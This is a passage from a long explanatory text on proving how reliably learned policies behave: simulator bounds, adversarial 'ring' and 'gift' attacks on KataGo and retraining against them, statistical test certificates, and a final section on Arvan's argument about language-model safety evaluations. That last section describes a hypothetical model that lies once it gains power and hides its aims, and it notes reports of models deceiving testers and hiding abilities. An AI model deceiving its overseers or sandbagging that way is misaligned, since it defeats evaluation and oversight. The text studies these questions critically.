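The theorem of Chen and colleagues, which bounds how far a policy falls short of the best one for reality, requires the stronger premise that reality is one of the simulators. Suppose there are 100 simulators, one of which is reality, and some policy with memory can work out during an episode which one it is in, losing at most 2 points in each. Domain randomization seeks the policy with the best average reward over the 100, so that policy's average loss is also at most 2 points, and its total loss is at most 200. No loss can be negative, so its loss in reality is at most 200. This bound is 100 times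 the average because all the loss might fall on reality. If reality is not among the 100, the bound on the total no longer limits the loss in reality.

When the parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing exactly the real values is zero, so Chen and colleagues use the chance of drawing a simulator close to reality. They also assume that the trained policy earns similar rewards in simulators close to reality. Suppose "close" means within 0.05 kilograms of the real mass and 0.01 of the real friction coefficient. In the ranges for the box, the chance of drawing a close value is 1 in 20 for each parameter and 1 in 400 for both, which multiplies the main part of the bound by 400. Doubling the width of both ranges raises the factor to 1,600. A wider range is more likely to include reality but weakens the guarantee, even though wider ranges helped in practice with the robot hand.

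The bound also limits only lost reward. The policy in the three-state example loses none, because action 1 earns the most reward available in reality as well as in the simulator. Its only fault is the harm it causes, which the bound does not limit.

### Fitting the randomization to real data

Engineers can often use recordings of the real robot to choose the ranges. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies a method that does this before training begins. Each recording consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. The method fits a bell curve over the simulator's parameters, choosing the center and width that make the recordings most probable. The policy then trains on simulators whose parameters are drawn from that curve.

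The main theorems assume that one setting of the parameters reproduces reality exactly and that the recordings can distinguish it from every other setting. Under these assumptions, the fitted curve narrows onto the true parameters as the recordings accumulate. The theorems describe the limit of unlimited data and do not give a number of recordings that would be enough.

The second assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose every recording shows the arm pushing a sliding box with 20 newtons. A 2-kilogram box with friction 0.5 accelerates at 5.1 meters per second squared, and so does a 2.5-kilogram box with friction 0.296. More recordings of this push cannot distinguish the two boxes, although a push of 8.5 newtons would move only the second. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then approaches the set of parameter distributions that match the recordings equally well, but they cannot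 bound the size of this set without further assumptions. In this example, the problem is easy to fix by having the arm push with a different force.

They also consider a reality that no setting of the simulator reproduces. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states, actions and outcomes, between an outcome's probability in reality and its probability in the fitted simulators. They prove that over H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's loss in reality is at most its loss in the fitted simulators plus 2H²Δ. For 100 steps, the added term is 20,000Δ. No policy can lose more than 100 points, so the bound is useful only if Δ is below 0.5%.

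More data does not remove this addition, which settles at the smallest approximation error that the family of simulators allows. The recordings also cannot establish the size of Δ, because Δ covers every state and action, including those that nobody has recorded.

### Two realities behind the same simulators

These theorems are useful even though engineers cannot verify all their assumptions. They show which errors matter, how the errors add up and how much slack a policy needs, and they explain why some training methods work better than others. But each assumes something about reality. Chen and colleagues assume that it belongs to the simulated family, as do Fickinger and colleagues in their main theorems. The weaker assumption, used by As and colleagues, is that reality is close enough to the family for the penalty to cover the difference.

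Extending the three-state example shows why simulation cannot supply such a premise. In a second possible reality, with the same simulators and budget, action 1 has a 55% chance of leading to state 1, as simulated, and action 2 has a 90% chance. Action 1 then costs 4.95 and is safe, while action 2 costs 8.1. Only a policy that always takes action 1 is safe in this reality, whereas only one that always takes action 2 was safe in the original.

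A method that uses only the simulators performs the same calculations in both cases, so it recommends the same policy in both. Any policy it recommends is unsafe in at least one case, regardless of the penalty, the ranges or the amount of simulated experience.

If the engineers know that reality is within 0.05 of the simulators, they can rule out the second reality, because its action 2 is 0.4 away from the simulated one. Action 2 then leads to state 1 with a chance of at most 55%, and its cost cannot exceed 4.95. This guarantee is sound, but it depends entirely on the 0.05 bound being correct.

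That figure has to come from outside the simulation. A hundred trials of action 2 on the real robot would easily distinguish a chance of 55% from one of 90%. For an arm that pushes boxes, such trials measure the mismatch only for the boxes tested, and the engineers still need a reason to think the next box is like those.

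## Go programs: training against each defeat as it is found

A robot's simulator always differs from reality, but a computer can reproduce the board game Go exactly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Because the simulation is exact, Go is a promising place to try covering every condition. Whenever the program loses in a new way, developers can add that defeat to its training.

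### Why self-play seems to cover the game

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network proposes moves for any position and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo searches through likely continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

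KataGo learns by *self-play*. It plays both sides of a game, and training then adjusts its network to propose the moves the search preferred and predict the actual winner. The improved network plays the next games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the version they studied had trained on 56.6 million such games. The computing would have taken at least 43 years on a single graphics processor of the type they use for comparison.

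There are good reasons to expect this training to be thorough. The opponent improves as fast as the program does, so self-play should expose any simple trick that beats the program, and training should teach the program to counter it. Mathematicians have proved that idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Some researchers argue that skilled play in real games is mostly *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, unlike in rock-paper-scissors. If so, a program that beats the best humans should lose only to stronger players.

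In self-play, the opponent always has the program's own habits. Because the opponent is part of the environment, a player with very different habits is a new condition, even though the rules are the same.

### An opponent that wins by playing badly

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned in much the same way as KataGo, with two main changes. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. It began with random weights and faced weak early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

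The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But in some positions whoever plays first loses stones, so passing is the right move. The new rule forced KataGo to play in those positions, and another attacker learned to set them up.

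Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often that estimate collapses only one move before the capture.

This attacker also beat the original, unpatched KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search lowered its win rate to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so play at this level is not transitive.

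Humans can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. In ordinary play, the human gets the head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a head start of two stones when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He had studied the program for months, and said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently on those terms.

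### Three defenses and the attackers that followed

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training against the ring attack in December 2022. At first 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network with only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

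Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from Wu's program and two other defenses. For one of these defenses, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. When they trained KataGo, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill.

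The other defense changed the network's design. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. A *transformer*, the design used in most language models, can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch by self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans.

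They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | New attacker's method | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
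| Same program | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After training on known positions, the programs never lost to the original attacker and were harder to beat with new attacks. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network had 65,536 visits. But a new "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones to capture one back, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to a larger ring.

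After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat. The attacker's success rate dropped quickly as the defender searched more, so the defense gave partial protection.

The transformer result counts against the idea that convolution is the cause. The original attacker had never played a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. But beating the transformer regularly took a lot of computing. The original attacker's training had already used about four times as much as the transformer's, and Tseng and colleagues trained it further before it won 78% of games. They also say that a much deeper transformer might do better. They now suspect self-play, because an opponent that plays exactly as the program does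 may never lead it into these positions. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work from the research institute FAR.AI, also mentions the game's strategic dynamics as a possible cause, but nobody has yet isolated either one.

### Why the patches stay narrow

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced a policy's tendency to run past it. The Go researchers also knew what to vary, and KataGo played many games from ring positions, but it still lost to rings of a different size or with a different group of stones inside. Humans find these differences subtle and all the rings about equally easy to defend against, and a novice can learn the defense from a short explanation.

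Adding a defeat to the training set teaches a Go network the right result in that position and similar ones, but the network's inductive bias determines which positions count as similar. The added games are consistent with both "protect large rings" and "protect rings shaped like these," another case of underdetermination. KataGo seems to have learned something closer to the second rule.

Patching one failure at a time can therefore succeed in two ways. Developers could find an example close to every failure, but doing so position by position is hopeless because Go has about 10^172 possible positions. Alternatively, the program could learn a general rule from a limited number of examples. Tseng and colleagues conclude that current training methods for Go do not generalize in this way.

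### Would enough rounds converge?

A defender of patching can reply that nine rounds are very few, and some evidence supports this reply. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so a faster way to find attacks would allow many more rounds. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needed more computing for each point of win rate against a retrained network than against the original. They consider it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing.

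An attacker's failure is weak evidence that a program is robust. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did relatively badly against the programs they were trained to beat. But the attacker from round nine beat every earlier version of the program, including those three, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three unsuccessful attackers had become stuck during training and that their opponents were no more robust than the final version of the program.

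Better evidence would come from many attackers with different starting points and training methods, each with a computing budget fixed in advance. If the computation needed to win kept growing much faster than the computation needed to defend, convergence would look likely. Researchers could also leave one kind of attack out of the training, such as the gift of two stones, and check whether the program resists it anyway. That would suggest the program had learned something more general than how to avoid its past defeats. Even then, the tests would show only that no attacker of these kinds wins within a certain budget. Showing that no attacker can win would take a proof about the whole game, and perfect play in Go is far beyond any computer.

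Go programs have changed since these tests. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2024 paper, presents a network that combines transformer and convolutional layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as stronger than a similar-sized convolutional network and more robust on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable. According to its release notes, KataGo added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026. KaTrain, a program for studying Go with KataGo, now comes with a transformer that is stronger per visit than the best networks of the older 18-block design. Greater strength does not show that a network is robust, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first attackers beat it. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and it is not known whether its successors would withstand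 a newly trained attacker.

### Failures by search and failures by chance

The attackers' win rates do not estimate how often KataGo would fail against ordinary opponents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ring attack requires 15 unusual moves and that an ordinary opponent makes each one independently one time in ten. The full sequence would occur once in 10^15 games, and the chance of it appearing in 56.6 million games would be about 1 in 18 million. An attacker that chooses those moves deliberately can produce the sequence repeatedly. This example fits KataGo's history. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

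The search also had advantages that a real opponent might lack. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker trained against it, and the attacker could query that network without limit. The attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. These low win rates offer limited reassurance, because Pelrine learned the strategy from game records alone and then beat Leela Zero with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

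Which failure rate matters depends on whether someone is trying to cause failures. Nobody arranges the boxes in a warehouse to defeat the robot arm, so its owner mainly needs to know how often a difficult box turns up. In automated trading, one of the applications Wang and colleagues worry about, other traders can profit by finding a program's weakness and triggering it repeatedly. A failure that would almost never happen by chance could then happen every day.

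For both kinds of system, the ring attack is evidence that huge and varied training can leave a whole family of conditions untested. KataGo's self-play did not reveal this gap, because the same program played both sides and misjudged the rings on each. Random trials of a finished system cannot rule out such gaps either, but they can put an upper limit on how often the system will encounter one by chance.

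## A drone with a certified success rate: what sampled trials can prove

If a policy succeeds in all 300 environments drawn independently from one distribution, its failure rate over that distribution is very probably below 1%. The proof takes a few lines and requires no knowledge of the policy, the task or the physics. More elaborate results use the same idea, and in 2020 researchers at Princeton used one to certify that a small drone would get through at least 88.6% of new obstacle courses, on average. All of these results apply only to new draws from the same distribution, or to conditions linked to those draws by an explicit assumption.

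### Three divided by the number of trials

Let p be the share of environments in which the policy fails. If testers draw n environments independently, the policy succeeds in all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So a policy that fails in at least 1% of environments has less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 300 trials.

To find the 95% upper bound for any n, we set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

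(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. After 1,000 it is 0.3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications. They credit it to Hanley and advise using it for n above 30. At 30 trials, it gives 10%, compared with the exact answer of 9.5%. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out, at this level of confidence, only injury rates above about 3%.

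The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the particular policy, as with the tester who draws 15 of 20 conditions at random. This matters when developers choose a policy using the same trials that certify it. Suppose a team trains 100 policies, each of which fails in 1.5% of environments, and tests each one in its own 300 environments. Each policy has about a 1.1% chance of passing all 300 trials, so on average about one of the 100 will. If the team reports that this policy's failure rate is below 1%, the report is false. The team has to test the chosen policy again in new environments or use a bound that accounts for choosing among 100 policies.

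A low failure rate can still mean many failures. An arm that pushes 1,000 boxes a day and has a certified rate of at most 0.3% might fail three times a day.

### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Some systems need far lower failure rates. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

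By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 10^−9 per hour with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) make a similar calculation for a system that may fail with a probability of 10^−9 on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

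Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by treating the failure rate as uncertain and updating beliefs about it. An observer with no initial opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. To expect a median of a billion hours before the first failure, this observer needs a billion hours of failure-free testing. Somebody who starts with strong beliefs needs less testing, but their conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. To expect a median of a million hours after a thousand-hour test, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand.

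Very reliable software does exist. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were from many copies in daily use, not from tests before release. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics that recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate with such tests.

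One way engineers have tried to get around the problem is to fix each failure as it appears, as KataGo's developer did with the ring attacks. The common faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that by the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. On that trend, it would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

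Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together in only about 3 runs in a trillion. For a program that runs once a second, this gives a failure probability of about 10^−8 per hour. But Butler and Finelli calculate in their earlier conference paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), that without independence the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing cannot determine the true figure, because joint failures would have to be as rare as failures of the whole system, and so equally hard to measure. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, multiple versions improved reliability much less than independence would imply.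 An input that one version gets wrong is probably hard, so the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Similarly, the ResNet-50 copies all did badly on pixelated photographs.

Fast simulation is a stronger reply than it was in 1993. The Princeton group's simulator completes a ground robot's five-second run in about 0.01 seconds, 500 times faster than reality. At that speed, 10,000 processors could simulate 3 billion hours in 25 days. But the resulting bound would hold only for the simulator, and even OpenAI's best block policy did much worse on the real hand than in simulation. To apply a failure rate of one in a billion to a real machine, engineers would need to know that the simulator's errors almost never cause a failure.

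### A thousand simulated obstacle courses

The drone needed a much lower success rate. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) used a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off vertically and then flies forward like a plane. It had to cross a netted area of 7 by 18 meters at 2 meters per second, avoid large cylinders for five seconds and land safely. Hitting a cylinder or the net counted as a failure.

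The researchers wrote 100 candidate policies of the same simple form. Each one measures the distance to obstacles in 40 directions and steers away from the near ones. The policies differ in how strongly they react to obstacles in each direction. The researchers then ran the candidates on 1,000 simulated courses.

Picking the best performer and reporting its score would repeat the mistake of the team with 100 policies. Instead, Majumdar and colleagues used a theorem from *PAC-Bayes* theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theorem applies to a random choice among policies: before each flight, the system draws one policy from a probability distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample of N training courses,

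average failure rate on new courses ≤ average failure rate on the training courses + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

The terms under the root have the following meanings:

- P₀ is the *prior*, a distribution over policies that the researchers must fix before they see any training course. For the drone, they gave each of the 100 policies the same probability, 1%.
- P is the distribution they choose after seeing the results. Both failure rates in the formula are averages over policies drawn from P.
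- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P has moved from P₀. To compute it, we multiply each policy's probability under P by the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, then add up the results. If P equals P₀, the divergence is zero. If P puts everything on one of the 100 policies, it is ln 100, or about 4.6.
- δ is the probability that the training courses happen to be misleading. The researchers set it to 1%.
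- N is the number of training courses, here 1,000.

With these values, ln(2√N/δ) is about 8.75. If P puts all its probability on one policy, the root is √(13.36/2,000), so the guarantee is about 8.2 percentage points worse than the training score. If the researchers ignored the results and kept P₀, the root would still be 6.6 points, so choosing among the 100 policies adds at most 1.6 points. With 10,000 courses, the root falls to 2.7 points even when P puts all its probability on one policy.

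Training chooses the P that minimizes the right-hand side, so it shifts probability toward a policy only if the gain on the training courses exceeds the rise in the divergence term. The final certificate comes from a tighter version of the inequality that is harder to write down. If a single policy failed on 5% of the training courses, the formula above would give a bound of 13.2% and the tighter version about 9.4%.

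The final bound on the drone's failure rate was 11.4%, which corresponds to a success rate of at least 88.6%. In a similar experiment with a simulated ground robot, the researchers checked how conservative such bounds are by running the finished policies on 100,000 more courses.

| Training courses | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
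| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The robot hardly improved with more training courses. What grew was the amount that the researchers could prove about it.

The method also works for neural networks, although the guarantee is looser. Majumdar and colleagues trained a network to choose how a robot arm should grasp an object, using 2,000 objects from a public collection. The prior and the final distribution both use a bell curve for each trained weight. The method certified a success rate of at least 70.6%, and the arm succeeded with 82.0% of 1,000 other objects, all in simulation. An identical network trained without the divergence term succeeded with 78.0% and had no certificate.

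Testing on those 1,000 extra objects gives a better bound than the theorem does. By ordinary statistics, 820 successes in 1,000 independent trials show with 99% confidence that the success rate is at least about 79%. PAC-Bayes methods are most valuable when environments are scarce, because they use the same environments for training and for the guarantee. If engineers can easily generate more environments, freezing the policy and testing it on new ones is simpler and usually gives a stronger guarantee.

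### Twenty real flights

Majumdar and colleagues define a novel environment as a "previously unseen" one. Their theorem assumes that the training environments and the later ones are all drawn independently from a single unknown distribution. Nobody needs to describe that distribution or know which environments are possible, but the certificate covers only new draws from it. The 88.6% is also an average over courses and over the random choice of policy, so the drone could still crash every time on some courses.

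The researchers flew the physical drone through 20 courses it had not trained on, and it succeeded on 18. The theorem does not cover these flights because the 1,000 training courses came from a simulator. The result is consistent with the certified rate, which would give about 17.7 successes on average, but 20 flights are too few to confirm that rate. Taken alone, 18 successes in 20 independent flights show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 72%.

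The experiment also removed some of the usual differences between simulation and reality. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system located the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The researchers had fitted the simulated flight behavior to recordings of the real drone. This was a sensible way to test the method, but a drone with its own camera would face errors that these flights did not include.

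### Courses from a different distribution

Majumdar and colleagues extend the theorem to later environments from another distribution, on the assumption that its KL divergence from the training distribution is at most a stated number B. If a policy fails in a share p of training environments, its later failure rate q must then satisfy

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.

The left-hand side is the divergence that remains when we sort environments only into successes and failures. Such sorting discards information, so it cannot increase the divergence.

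In their example, the ground robot trained on courses where small obstacles were more common than large ones. In the later courses, all radii from 0.1 to 1.1 meters were equally common, which made the average radius 0.11 meters larger. The divergence bound B was 0.0819. After training on 5,000 courses, the robot had a guaranteed success rate of 80.3% on any distribution within that bound, and its estimated rate on the new courses was 91.8%. The guarantee for the training distribution alone was 93.0%, so allowing for change lowered it by about 13 points. More training courses cannot remove most of that drop, because it comes from B.

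The same allowance is proportionally much larger for rare failures. With p = 0.1% and B = 0.0819, the inequality gives q of about 3.2%, so a change of the size in this example could make a one-in-a-thousand failure about 32 times as common.

The extension does not cover new kinds of conditions. In the example, training could produce every obstacle size that appeared later, and only the frequencies changed. If the later distribution gives any probability to an environment that training could never produce, such as a course with a glass wall, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The researchers could calculate B because they had designed both distributions. In practice, engineers have to estimate it from what they know about where the drone will fly, much as the mismatch bounds for simulators require outside knowledge of reality.

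### Designing from samples: the scenario approach

Control engineers often begin with a quantity to optimize, such as the smallest force that will move any box a warehouse might receive. Each of the infinitely many possible boxes sets a constraint on the force. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes a method for problems like this. The engineer draws N conditions at random (here, N boxes) and finds the best design that satisfies their constraints.

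*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) states how many samples are enough:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here ε is the largest share of conditions in which the engineer will accept a violated constraint, β is the probability that the sample is misleading, and d is the number of quantities the engineer must choose. With ε = 1%, β = one in a million and d = 5, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 5), or 3,764 samples. Several papers on the method use an exact but less convenient condition, which requires only about 2,330.

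Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra samples because β appears inside a logarithm. Lowering β from 5% to one in a million adds 2,164 samples in this example. But lowering ε from 1% to one in a billion would multiply the total number of samples by 10 million, so the method has the same limit as ordinary testing.

The force example has only one quantity to choose, so d = 1 and the exact condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. The 3/n rule comes from this equation. The engineer samples 299 boxes and picks the smallest force that moves all of them. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of new boxes will need more force.

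To see why d matters, imagine 300 sampled boxes in random order. The smallest force that works for the first 299 fails on the last only if the last is the most demanding, which has probability 1/300. In a convex problem with d quantities to choose, at most d of the sampled conditions determine the best design, so the corresponding probability is at most d/300. Like Laplace's rule, this argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the boxes is equally likely.

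If the samples come from the box-pushing arm's original training distribution, the chosen force will not move the 5-kilogram box, but the guarantee is still true.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) states the standard conditions: the samples must be independent, and the problem must be *convex* and have a single best solution. Convexity means, roughly, that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. For example, a force halfway between two that move the box also moves it. Neural networks don't have this property, since averaging the weights of two good policies may give a bad one. By the formula, a network with a million weights would also need more than 200 million samples, even for ε = 1%.

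Recent work relaxes some of these conditions. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) extends the method to non-convex problems and to designs that may violate some of the sampled constraints. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) certify designs from the same data that produced them, without holding any out for a separate test. This work is about control design, not trained robot policies. For a trained network, the 3/n rule is still the simplest certificate because it does not depend on how many weights the policy has or how it was trained.

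*Performative Scenario Optimization* addresses a different weakness. A decision can change the conditions in which it operates, as when a new trading program changes how other traders behave. The theorem uses samples gathered under one decision to bound how often the new solution would violate its constraint under the same conditions. Using the new solution may change those conditions, and the bound carries over only if they stay the same. KataGo's opponents changed in this way when the attackers trained against each new version.

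### The share of conditions that nobody sampled

All of these certificates can be combined with an estimate of how often something new turns up. Let s be the share of deployment episodes that fall outside the sampled distribution, such as pushes of a leaking box, and let p be the certified upper bound on the failure rate inside it. If the policy fails in a share q of the outside episodes, its overall failure rate is at most

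(1 − s)p + sq.

If we assume nothing about the episodes outside the sampled distribution, q could be as high as 1, and the bound becomes (1 − s)p + s. After 1,000 clean trials, p is 0.3%. If 1% of deployment episodes are outside the distribution, the overall bound is 0.297% + 1%, or about 1.3%, more than four times the certified figure. A million clean trials would lower p to 0.0003%, but the overall bound would still be slightly above 1%.

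Nobody can improve this bound without a further assumption, because a policy that always fails outside the sampled conditions would pass the same trials as one that never fails there. If a system must fail less than once in a billion hours, novel conditions can therefore occur in at most one hour in a billion, unless engineers know something about how the system behaves in them.

They often do know something. If the engineer calculates that the arm fails with at most 10% of leaking boxes, and leaks are the only new condition, the bound in the example falls from 1.3% to about 0.4%.

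Engineers can also measure s. Suppose they inspect 3,000 randomly chosen episodes from real use and find none outside the sampled distribution. By the 3/n rule, s is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the overall bound is again about 0.4%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in both together is at least 90%. But the inspectors have to recognize novel conditions, and an unmodeled factor is often one that nobody thought to record.

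Better still, they can run the trials themselves in randomly chosen real episodes. The trials then follow the deployment distribution, so leaking boxes appear in them as often as they appear in use. This works until deployment conditions change, as the forest trail did for the bicycle robot within about two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another, and that nobody knows how to measure and compare the stress that different environments put on a program. An opponent who keeps producing the novel condition pushes s toward 1.

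The table gives the main assurances, with the assumption behind each and what would break it.

| Claim | Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| After n clean trials, the failure rate is at most 3/n (95% confidence) | The trials are independent draws from the conditions of use, and nobody used them to choose the policy | A change in conditions, picking the best of many policies on their test scores, an opponent |
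| Three voting versions, each wrong in a share p of runs, fail together in about 3p² | The versions fail independently | Inputs that are hard for every version |
| PAC-Bayes: the average failure rate is at most the training rate plus a term for the choice of policy | Training and later environments come from one distribution, and the prior predates the data | Differences between simulator and reality, or any other change of distribution |
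| Extended PAC-Bayes: a similar bound holds for other distributions | Their KL divergence from the training distribution is at most B | An underestimate of B, or any condition that training could never produce |
| Scenario approach: the design violates its constraint in at most a share ε of conditions | Independent draws, a convex problem and a single best solution | Neural-network policies, conditions that react to the design |
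| Real cost is at most simulated cost plus a mismatch term | Engineers know a limit on the mismatch | A physical effect that exceeds the limit |
| The overall failure rate is at most (1 − s)p + s | At most a share s of episodes fall outside the sampled distribution | Novel conditions that become more common or go unrecognized |

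## Language models that pass safety evaluations

Developers want a language model to be aligned, meaning that human values guide what it does. Before release, they test it on large sets of prompts, many meant to provoke harmful answers, and check the replies. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that such tests can never show that a model is aligned, however many it passes.

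By Arvan's figures, ChatGPT has about 1.75 trillion adjustable weights, so for practical purposes it could learn infinitely many rules, and people can put it into endlessly many situations. Researchers can test only a tiny share of these situations. They have never tested a model that had real power over humanity, because no model has had it. Arvan compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other, which has the structure of Goodman's "grue", is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Every test result before that date would fit both rules, so researchers would find out which one the model had learned only when it was too late. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one.

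Arvan is right that both rules fit the tests, but the proof requires less than he assumes. A network with 1.75 trillion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(28 trillion) possible settings, which is a finite number. One untested situation is enough for two rules to agree on every test and still differ.

Arvan also draws conclusions that his argument does not support. He calls alignment "a fool's errand", but a model may have learned the plain rule about telling the truth even if nobody can prove it. He expects that a misaligned model would probably hide its aims until it could do harm. Counting the rules that fit the tests cannot show that this is probable, because endlessly many harmless rules fit them too. His evidence is that language models have deceived testers and hidden their abilities. That evidence is relevant, but using it this way means predicting behavior in new conditions from behavior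 in old ones, which he says safety researchers cannot do.

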